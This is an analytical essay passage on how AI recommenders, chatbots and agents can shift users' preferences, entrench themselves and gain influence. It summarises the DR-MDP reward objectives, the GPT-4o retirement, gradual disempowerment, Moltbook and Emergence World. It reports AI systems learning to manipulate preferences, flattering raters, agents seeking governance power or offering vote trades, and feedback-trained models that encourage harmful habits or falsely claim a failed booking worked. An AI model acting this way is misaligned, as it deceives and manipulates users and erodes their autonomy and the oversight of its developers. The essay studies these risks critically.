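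In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the evidence of a learned incentive was that the recommender showed left-wing users right-wing articles they rarely clicked on, then left-wing articles they clicked on more than before. A platform could look for this by training two recommenders that differ only in their time horizon and assigning each to a random group of users. If the long-horizon recommender got fewer clicks at first and more later, and its users' tastes had changed in the meantime, that would be fairly good evidence that it had learned to benefit from the change. The platform would also have to check that the later clicks didn't come from better knowledge of users' existing tastes, because a recommender that experiments early to learn what people like also loses clicks at first.

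The X data don't support the mechanism in that simulation either. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent, but this didn't noticeably change Democrats' opinions, and the experiment found no overall rise in hostility between the parties. Greater exposure might have had a different effect.

### From feeds to chatbots

A chatbot's developers could create the same incentive. Krueger and colleagues point out that any system trained partly on human feedback can improve its score by changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A chatbot that gradually taught its users to enjoy flattery would get better ratings for flattering them.

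This depends on who gives the ratings and when. If paid reviewers score isolated replies, changes in a user's tastes don't affect the reward, so the causal diagram has no path through those tastes to the reward. The path appears if users give the ratings and training includes ratings given after their tastes have changed. It could also appear if a company tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one whose users are most satisfied after three months. Like population-based training, that choice would favour long-term effects, even if each version were trained only on the reward for its next reply.

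Memory lets a system tailor its strategy to each user. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender needed a record of a user's clicks to work out which way to push that user, and a chatbot that forgets everything between conversations couldn't carry out such a plan over several weeks. Such a chatbot could still have habits that change most people in the same direction. The programs in Krueger's game had no information about earlier rounds, yet selection favoured the ones that invested in the future.

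Preference shifts are harder to study when a system writes free text. A recommender chooses from a catalogue, so researchers can count how many conservative posts it shows and compare this with a random recommender, the baseline Carroll and colleagues use. Random text from a chatbot would be gibberish, and there is no obvious alternative baseline. A chatbot can also write an argument for one person, which gives it more ways to change someone's mind than choosing between existing articles. But with so many possible replies, trial and error might take much longer to find the ones whose benefits arrive weeks later.

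AI agents that can act on a user's behalf might not need to change the user's mind at first. On X, people had to choose to follow the activists whose posts they kept seeing. An agent with access to someone's accounts could add the subscriptions itself, and they would remain after the user stopped using the agent.

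## When is a lasting change in a person acceptable?

Good teachers and doctors also change people in lasting ways. A child who learns to read can't go back to seeing a page as meaningless marks, and a patient who starts taking insulin may depend on it for life. A pupil who trusts a piano teacher learns more from each lesson, so the teacher's influence accumulates. Accumulation, durability and dependence therefore don't show on their own that anything has gone wrong. Someone still has to judge whether the change was good for the person, and the person's own judgement may have changed too.

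### A model in which the person changes

Most methods of training AI systems assume that what a person wants stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. (Micah Carroll also led the earlier work on safe shifts in recommender systems.)

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions a system can take, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, adds a set of cognitive states that the person can be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person rates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In symbols, a DR-MDP is

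⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

Here S is the set of world states, Θ the set of cognitive states and A the set of actions. The transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability that action a, taken in world state s and cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the rating the person gives that step when in cognitive state θ. An action can change the person as well as the world, and each version of the person has their own reward function.

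In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and being left alone turns him back into his usual self. The usual Bob rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, while the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100. Suppose both rate being left alone at 0 and the system acts once a day for three days. If it shows him conspiracy theories every day, the usual Bob rates the whole plan at −300 and the conspiracy theorist at +300.

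Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every version of the person the system could bring about. More information about Bob wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the model already includes perfect knowledge of how both versions of him rate everything.

The pattern of the conspiracy theorist's ratings isn't enough reason to discount them, because a change that many people would think was good could produce exactly the same ratings. Suppose Bob is instead a boy who hates piano practice, a lesson makes him love it, and missing a lesson makes him hate it again. Many people would think the lessons were good for him. Carroll and colleagues also find that a different story can make the same influence seem desirable, and conclude that the formal structure of a case may not settle what the system should do. Accumulation, durability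 and dependence have the same limit, because they describe how a change behaves over time and not what the person ends up believing or wanting.

### Whose ratings should count?

Anyone who designs a training objective for such a system chooses, deliberately or not, which version of the person rates each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options. The table shows the best policy under each for Bob's three days, using the ratings above.

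| Objective | Whose ratings count | If Bob starts as his usual self | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is each day | Conspiracy theories every day | Conspiracy theories every day |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, looking one day ahead | Leave him alone | Conspiracy theories every day |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Conspiracy theories every day | Conspiracy theories every day |
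| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone | Conspiracy theories every day |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Conspiracy theories on the first day only |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is each day, if the system doesn't alter how he develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
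| ParetoUD | Every version the system could bring about | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

**The current self.** Real-time reward lets whoever lives through a day rate it, which sounds fair. Recommender systems trained on clicks over a long period use something close to this. With the usual Bob, the system loses 100 points on the first day, regains them on the second and is ahead from the third. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second. If the average rating after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon the best policy is always to change the person.

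Myopic reward counts only the next step, but it still rewards influence that works immediately, as in the news app example. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces users' trust in the site later, which a myopic system doesn't take into account. A longer horizon would help, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Myopic training is also bad for teaching, because if a difficult idea takes ten steps to explain, rewarding each step separately can't reward the system for the pupil's eventual understanding.

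**The final self.** The argument for final reward is that people often judge things better in hindsight. But final reward also gives the system the most freedom to influence people, because the system only has to win them over by the end. This takes one day with Bob, who rates that day's conspiracy theory at +100 by the evening. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. Reviewers compare replies after reading them, so a reply can score well by flattering the reviewer, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

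Another of their examples is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her later satisfaction, the assistant may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling happy about it, which would have horrified her at the start.

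Rewarding an AI according to a person's initial preferences (initial reward) removes the direct benefit of changing those preferences, but it can lead the AI to stop people from changing their minds. For example, a therapy chatbot could learn Charlie's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It would then keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Charlie for his preferences again later may not fix the problem, because by then the chatbot has helped to keep them the same.

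An assistant that optimizes initial reward can even push people away from the preferences it is supposed to respect. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would dislike the life and rate each further step at −10. If the assistant is judged by his original ambition, it should still keep encouraging him to write for the rest of his life.

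**The uninfluenced self.** Natural shifts reward, which resembles the safe shifts in Carroll's earlier work, lets people change their minds for their own reasons. But it gives no weight to improvements in someone's judgement that only the system could have brought about. It also fails in Derek's case if he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, because the assistant still earns the most reward by turning him into an unhappy poet.

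Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from changing how the person's preferences develop. That would protect Derek, but it would also rule out lessons that made a boy love the piano. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

Designers could instead choose one version of the person as the authority on whether a change is acceptable, such as who they would be without their cognitive biases. This works if the designers choose well, but people disagree about which version to choose.

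ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, avoids the choice by giving every version a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

expected rating of π by θ ≥ expected rating of doing nothing by θ, for every θ in Θ

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one such that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. A policy that causes lasting change can pass. For example, a language course passes if the person would rate it above having no course both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker.

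The difficulty is that every version of the person in Θ gets a veto, and Θ contains every version the system could bring about under some policy, including policies it would never follow. A maths tutor that could make a pupil hate maths by teaching badly would therefore need the approval of the version of the pupil who hates maths, and who might have preferred no lessons at all. A system with more ways of changing people faces more vetoes, and Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings only inaction would pass.

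These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self's preferences should take priority.

### Asking people what they want to want

A person can also have preferences about their own preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a recommender should consult these meta-preferences before it changes anyone's tastes. For example, one person may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, while another may dislike exercise but wish they liked it. A recommender with this information could help the second person acquire a taste for exercise without reinforcing the first person's taste for the film.

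They object that neither safe shifts nor the causal methods of Farquhar and colleagues can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app penalized for changing people's tastes would be less likely to help him.

People also care how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to grow fond of opera by going to performances but would resent it if a music service had arranged the change without asking. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender should predict how a recommendation would change a user's preferences and ask permission before making it, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that someone wrongly listed as a fan of 1970s musicals could point out the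 mistake.

The DR-MDP has no direct way to represent such wishes. Its reward functions assign values to actions and their results, so Bob can rate being shown conspiracy theories, but he can't separately rate becoming someone who enjoys them. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to let people rate changes from one reward function to another.

But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also change users' meta-preferences, or what they want to want, and then change their tastes with their full approval. They say nobody knows how easy this would be, though they think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But Alice's assistant changed that wish by making her less worried about her health, so by the end she may not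 have wanted to want better food.

A designer could protect Alice by recording her meta-preferences before she used the assistant. But the record would not reflect any changes she later made for good reasons, which is lock-in again. Using her latest meta-preferences would bring back the incentive to influence them. So the choice between the initial, current and final self also arises for meta-preferences. Consulting them still helps in ordinary cases, because a system would have to change both a person's preferences and their meta-preferences, and the person might notice.

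### Changes that are hard to judge beforehand

Asking permission works less well when people can't imagine what they are agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices such as whether to become a parent. Having a child can teach someone what being a parent is like in a way that nothing else could, and can also change what they care about most. So they can't work out beforehand how much they would value the result. Asking parents doesn't fully solve this, because having children has changed their values too. Paul suggests that people can instead decide based on whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be like.

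Following a recommendation rarely changes a person as much as having a child does. Someone can try a musical for an evening and go back to what they liked before. A long relationship with an AI companion might be closer to Paul's cases, if it changes what people look for in company. A new user who was warned that many users come to prefer the companion to their friends would know what might happen, but not whether they would be right to prefer it.

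People may also approve of a change only because they have lost the alternatives. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call preferences formed this way adaptive. Elster contrasts this unnoticed adjustment with deliberately shaping one's desires to fit what is possible. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have raised a similar concern about people in long-term poverty, who may say they are content because they have learned not to hope for much.

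Suppose a man's friends move away and he comes to prefer a chatbot's company. If he would drop the chatbot as soon as a friend moved back, his preference was probably adaptive, meaning that it was shaped by what was available. Adaptive preferences aren't necessarily bad. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many are rational and worth pursuing, and uses the person's own endorsement to tell the good ones from the bad. A retired runner who learns to love swimming has adapted to a bad knee, but few people would say she doesn't really like it.

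A person's later contentment deserves more doubt when the system itself removed the alternatives. If the chatbot had encouraged the man to stop answering his friends' calls, his contentment would be poor evidence that the chatbot had not harmed him. Dependence is therefore useful as a criterion even though a lasting change of taste could be for better or worse, because losing alternatives makes it harder for people to find out whether they still want what they have.

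### Losing a skill and being in someone's power

The same questions arise when people's skills change. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deskilling from disempowerment, using its example of a navigator who switches from the stars to GPS. On its account, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed that skill to see a situation accurately, judge it for themselves or act on their values.

By this standard, a programmer who forgets how to sort a list by hand has probably lost nothing important, but someone who can no longer work out how they feel about a quarrel without asking a chatbot has probably lost something important.

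People can also be disempowered without losing any skill. In another example from the paper, a busy resident who wants to protect a forest from a plan to clear it asks an AI system to write a public comment, and the comment fails to express that view. The resident still had the skill to write a better one.

The paper also does not treat all deference as harmful. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority over them. The researchers consider such arrangements riskier when people enter them without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

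All this concerns what actually happens to people. The philosopher Philip Pettit would also ask what someone else could do to them. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends an account of freedom as non-domination. On this account, a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere at will and so the slave depends on the master's goodwill. Oberman's measure of power is similar, since it also counts a loss even when the system treats people well.

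The two views can disagree about the navigator. If GPS always gives the right position, *Who's in Charge?* would find no disempowerment. But the United States government runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. On Pettit's view, a navigator with no other way to find a position might be dominated even on days when the signal was perfect. Receivers can now also use satellite systems run by other governments, which reduces the United States government's power over the navigator. So the navigator can become freer without relearning how to navigate by the stars.

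Pettit argues that power dominates people only when it is arbitrary, meaning that nothing forces whoever holds it to take account of their interests. This is his reply to the objection that everyone depends on surgeons, bakers and power companies, since professional rules, courts and competitors can force them to consider the people they serve. With a chatbot, the power usually belongs to the company that runs it. When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its companions, users who had become attached had no say in the decision. Pettit's objection would have applied even before the change, when the company had this power but had not yet used it.

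Meeting one of these standards doesn't guarantee meeting the other. A company fully accountable to its users could still offer a chatbot that distorted their beliefs, and an excellent chatbot could come from a company with no accountability at all. Judging whether reliance is acceptable therefore requires looking at both the person's life and the company's power over it.

### What developers tell their models

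Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can provide it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. People can also turn to Claude for emotional support, but Claude should show that it cares about them having other good sources of support.

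This makes the person's considered judgment the authority, much like privileged reward. Claude has to estimate that judgment and could be wrong, and the judgment itself may have changed after months of talking to Claude.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, warns the model against relying too heavily on such estimates. According to the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised version published on 29 October 2026 tells the model to consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think again. The model can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as though they had already changed their mind.

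The Spec also covers a case very like Alice's, in which a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. The model should check with them first, then order the cake if they say they want it despite the earlier instruction. thezvi would let people make such a rule at least considerably harder to undo. That would help Alice keep to her diet, but it would also make it harder for her to drop it for a good reason.

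Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision adds principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. In one example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it. Ashton and Franklin similarly propose that a recommender should show users what it has inferred about their preferences. OpenAI accepts that current models don't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

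These rules mostly concern how a model should treat a person, which is also the subject of *Who's in Charge?* They do less about the power that worries Pettit. According to Infobae, OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 and again in October. The company invites public comment, but someone who has organized their work around the model can't veto the next revision.

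## When does an AI system's position become hard to reverse?

In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, even though users have no formal veto over the company's decisions. Six months later OpenAI retired the model again, and it did not reverse the decision when users protested.

Entrenchment is a matter of degree, and the natural measure is how much it would cost to remove whoever or whatever holds the position.

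### How a useful system becomes costly to remove

Suppose a hospital starts using an AI system to write its nurses' rotas. In the first week, the two people who used to write them still work there, and dropping the system would cost about £5,000. Five years later, dropping it would cost £400,000. Both people have retired, and nobody else has learned the job because the system does it. The firm that made the old rota software has closed. The hospital's agreement with the nurses' union defines a fair rota as one that the system scores above 80. Ward managers have made their plans around the system and would oppose any change.

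A better system might save the hospital £50,000 a year. At the start, those savings would have covered the cost of switching in about five weeks. Now that would take eight years, so the hospital will probably keep the worse system. That system hasn't persuaded anyone of anything in the meantime, and its rotas may be no better than they were in the first week.

Four things made the system's position harder to reverse: lost skill, the lack of an alternative, a rule that gives the system a role, and people who defend it. They need different remedies. Relearning a skill takes months, even for a hospital with plenty of money. A new supplier may appear if enough hospitals want one. The hospital and the union could rewrite their agreement in an afternoon, but only if both want to, and the ward managers may persuade them not to.

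Lost skills and missing alternatives also make people dependent, and economists would count much of the £400,000 as switching costs. But rules and defenders can entrench a system that nobody depends on. If the law required hospitals to file a form through one program, that program would be hard to remove even if staff could do the job with pen and paper.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release on 13 May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users objected under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

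OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models by then offered more warmth and more ways to customise their manner, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

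The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users had lost access in August. If OpenAI included them in the total, the share was higher among people who could still choose the model.

The second round of protests was well organised. A petition attracted more than 20,000 signatures, and some users in China wrote to investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. OpenAI still retired the model in February, although it had backed down in August, when the model's position was harder to reverse. In between, the company had made its newer models more like GPT-4o to address the lack of an alternative, which was one reason removal had been difficult.

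The case gives some evidence of dependence. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts from the first round of protests. About 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as having built work around the model's quirks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. Some posts described both, and about two thirds described neither. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, but the posts about disrupted work don't fit that reading well. Nor does a comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) from a user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself. However, people can be annoyed at a worse product without being dependent on the old one.

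Like the Reddit posts about Replika, these posts can't show how common dependence was among all users. They also can't show accumulation. Many supporters had used GPT-4o for a long time, but nobody measured whether it could change their choices more easily at the end of that time than at the beginning.

There is better evidence that the attachment lasted. A Chinese news report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), describes supporters still campaigning in October 2026, eight months after the retirement. On 7 October, one proposed that OpenAI release the trained model for anyone to run. However, developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o, so contact hadn't stopped for everyone. The supporter who made the proposal had used one for a live video conversation that same week. OpenAI plans to withdraw the oldest of these versions on 23 October.

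Nothing in the case shows that GPT-4o sought to keep its position. A warm model would win defenders whether or not it was disposed to seek them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal, but that warning is about the effect of the model's manner. Wu records that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. The post expressed an opinion and gave no evidence that the model had tried to stay. Such evidence would have to come from conversations, for instance if GPT-4o had urged people to campaign for it when they hadn't raised the subject, but Lai and Wu studied public posts.

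OpenAI says that feedback from the protests directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If developers copy the trait that made users defend a model into its successors, it can outlast that model, even if no model has ever sought influence.

### Losing influence that nobody seized

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o because it had both the authority to do so and a replacement. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could become unable in practice to reverse their reliance on AI, even without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power.

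"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies, cultures and governments working in their interests. Some influence is explicit, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest is implicit and exists because institutions need people. A government funded mainly by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies' profits, citizens might still have the vote, but the government would have lost that reason to look after them.

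In this account, the loss starts with ordinary business decisions. A firm replaces workers with AI because it is cheaper, and its rivals have to follow or lose customers. Young people stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. This leaves fewer people able to do the work and makes AI more necessary. The hospital has a similar problem, but here people give up the skill before the system can do the job. Companies that profit from the change can then spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have slowed it. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be effectively irreversible.

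One way to measure implicit influence is labour's share of national income, which has reportedly stayed at around 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. A steep fall would suggest that the economy needed people less. Average incomes could hide this, because people might get richer while their share of economic decisions shrank. But a falling share wouldn't show that the change was irreversible. Showing that would require finding out how many people could still do the work and whether governments could still make firms employ them.

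The argument is plausible but hard to test, because no society has yet stopped needing most of its workers. Norway is a weak comparison. Its government has drawn a large income from oil for decades, and the country is still a democracy, which suggests that established institutions can survive when a state relies less on taxing wages. But Norway still needs nurses, teachers and engineers, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about a state that needs hardly anyone, and about many countries moving towards that condition at once.

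### Counting who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) look for something easier to count. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

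One proposal is to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows how this changes if the committee loses members or gives seats to AI systems.

| Voting members | Size of minimal coalitions | Number of them | Only people | Only AI systems |
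|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human seats disenfranchisement and the gain of seats by AI systems enfranchisement. With five seats, the size and number of minimal coalitions stay the same whoever holds the seats. Only the membership of those coalitions shows that, in the last committee, the AI systems can outvote the people and the people need at least one AI system's vote to win.

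AI systems can also reduce human agency by controlling the agenda. Suppose five people still do all the voting, but an AI system chooses which two of 20 proposals they vote on. Any three of them can decide between those two, but even all five together cannot get any of the other 18 adopted. Counting the coalitions that can win the final vote would not reveal this problem. The count has to cover every option that could have come up, which would be difficult in less simple cases.

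Moon and Boudreaux identify the far end of the process as a state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. That coalition could be one AI system that nobody can overrule. But the condition also fits a jury that has to be unanimous, because its only decisive coalition is the whole jury. So the condition is alarming only if the coalition leaves out people who ought to have a say.

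Whether such a state is irreversible depends on what counts as a choice. A council might let an AI system make all its spending decisions one day and take the power back the next. The system would be entrenched only if it also controlled who made those decisions, or if the council no longer had anyone who could draw up a budget. Moon and Boudreaux allow for the second possibility by recommending that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. The hospital could do this by writing one ward's rota by hand for a week every year and recording how long it took. If the task took two days in the first year and nine in the fifth, the hospital would know it was losing the ability to write rotas itself while it could still do something about it.

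### Popular agents on Moltbook

AI agents can also gain positions among other agents. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, modelled on Reddit. In *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook*, PropensityLabs examined the 1,000 most upvoted posts from a few days. It used Gemini, Google's language model, to judge which posts showed agents trying to gain or keep influence on the site in ways their designers had not intended.

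Gemini flagged 93 posts. It classified 55 of them as attempts by the agent to change how the site was governed, for example by proposing rules that would give agents more authority. The 65 agents that wrote the flagged posts were 0.52 per cent of all authors but had received 64 per cent of all upvotes. PropensityLabs concluded that such behaviour is a way to become popular.

The figures don't establish that. Any agent that wrote one of the 1,000 most upvoted posts is already popular, so almost any 65 authors from this sample would have far more upvotes than the average agent. It is fairer to compare flagged posts with unflagged ones. The flagged posts got about 1.5 times as many upvotes. At that rate, the 93 flagged posts received only about 13 per cent of the upvotes in the sample, so most of the 64 per cent must have come from other posts by the same agents. One agent, Senator_Tommy, wrote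 23 per cent of the flagged posts, so its popularity could explain part of the difference between flagged and unflagged posts.

It is also unclear how many of the flags were right, because PropensityLabs doesn't report checking them against a record of what happened. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergence World*, where a Gemini model looked for deception in simulated towns of AI agents. They confirmed 12 of the model's 28 flags in one town, rejected or reclassified seven, and couldn't settle the other nine.

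It also does not report checking whether people had prompted the posts. Someone who sets up an agent can tell it to behave like a power-hungry politician, and an agent called Senator_Tommy may well have had such instructions. In that case, the posts would reflect the owner's sense of humour more than any disposition of the model.

An AI agent can sincerely call for more authority without gaining it. In the town that ran on xAI's Grok, Akkil and colleagues counted about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but they could confirm only two such trades across all five towns. PropensityLabs did not examine whether any of the 55 governance posts changed how Moltbook worked, or whether the agents that wrote them would have been hard to remove. It tested whether agents imitated the power-seeking posts they saw, and so far had found no sign of this.

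An agent that wanted allies might also find other models unhelpful. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 24 language models would help a requester gain power or take it from someone else. When the requester described itself as an AI agent instead of a person, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests to take someone's power and rose by about 40 per cent for requests that shifted no power. Each test was a single message, so the results can't show how agents would treat one another after working together for weeks.

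### Early leads that last

Emergence World ran longer. Each of its five towns had ten agents and lasted 15 days. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four models. Agents could pass a proposal with 70 per cent of the vote, and some proposals had effects that nobody could undo, such as deleting an agent.

The towns started with the same rules and roles but ended up very differently. The town that ran on Anthropic's Claude kept all ten agents and added 32 articles to its constitution, while the Grok town lost all its agents within four days. Akkil and colleagues report that the differences were essentially settled within the first week. But nobody tried to change a town's course after that week, so the finding shows that the outcomes were predictable, but not whether they were hard to reverse.

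The mixed town ended with three agents. Two votes out of three is 67 per cent, which was too few to pass a proposal put to all the survivors, so such a proposal needed all three votes. That left the town with a single minimal coalition, the formal end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe. The town reached this state because the other voters had died, not because any agent had taken control.

Simpler experiments show how one model can come to dominate a group without trying to. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, one agent produces a meaningless five-letter label and another adds it to its memory of the last 20 labels it has received. Each group mixed agents from a large, a medium and a small model, and each agent's memory was initially filled with its model's own label. The instructions mentioned no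 reward and no goal of reaching agreement.

In all seven model families, the group most often settled on the label of the strongest model. When only two models played, the stronger one won between 67 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the family. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to larger models more consistently repeating the most common label in their memory, which makes other models' labels less likely to change their output. The stronger models therefore influenced the group without seeking influence. This influence may also be fairly easy to reverse, because in earlier work the researchers cite, a committed minority of scripted agents overturned a convention that a group had already adopted.

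In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of agents correct an early mistake by themselves. They had 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, choose among 48 new songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended the songs it judged good enough. Agents in some groups could see how many recommendations each song already had. Agents in the other groups couldn't, so their choices showed how appealing the songs were on their own.

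For all 13 models, when agents saw the songs ranked by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did. In an older experiment with people, good songs tended to recover from a bad start, and popularity moved closer to appeal in 15 of 16 groups. The AI groups showed no consistent recovery. The comparison is rough because the people listened to recordings and the agents only read lyrics. The AI groups might also have recovered in a longer experiment. More capable models strayed less from their independent judgement, but that didn't guarantee recovery in their groups.

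A song cannot seek anything, yet it can gain a lead that grows with each recommendation and that a group fails to correct. The same process might explain some of the concentration of upvotes on Moltbook. If the site shows popular posts first, a few agents that were lucky in the first hours could have collected most of the upvotes, whatever they wrote about. Researchers could test this by showing some agents the posts in random order and checking whether the same authors still got the most upvotes.

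## How could a test show that a system seeks lasting influence?

An AI system can gain lasting influence without seeking it, so a test would need to measure separately how using the system changes people and whether the system behaves differently when lasting influence would benefit it.

### What existing tests capture

Gausen describes five ways of testing for influence, from the simplest to the most demanding. Researchers can check whether a model refuses to manipulate people, let it talk to simulated users, ask experts to provoke it, study records of real conversations, or run randomised trials with people. Refusal checks and simulated conversations are the most common because developers can repeat them often.

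A test of single conversations can miss patterns that appear only across several. *Long-term Measurements* gives the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation might be curiosity, but ten spread over ten weekly conversations could point to a more serious problem. The amount of text is similar in both cases, so a test that ignores dates can't distinguish them.

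Oberman adds that safety tests examine a model's disposition, but that its memory and the length of its relationship with a user matter just as much. If so, a developer who adds memory to a chatbot should test it again, even if the model hasn't changed.

### What a model learned from users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of rewarding a language model for pleasing its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the model to write more as it had in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less as it had in the lowest-rated sixteenth. This imitates a company that trains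 its model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

They used four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user feels drawn to something harmful, such as drugs or gambling | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
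| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

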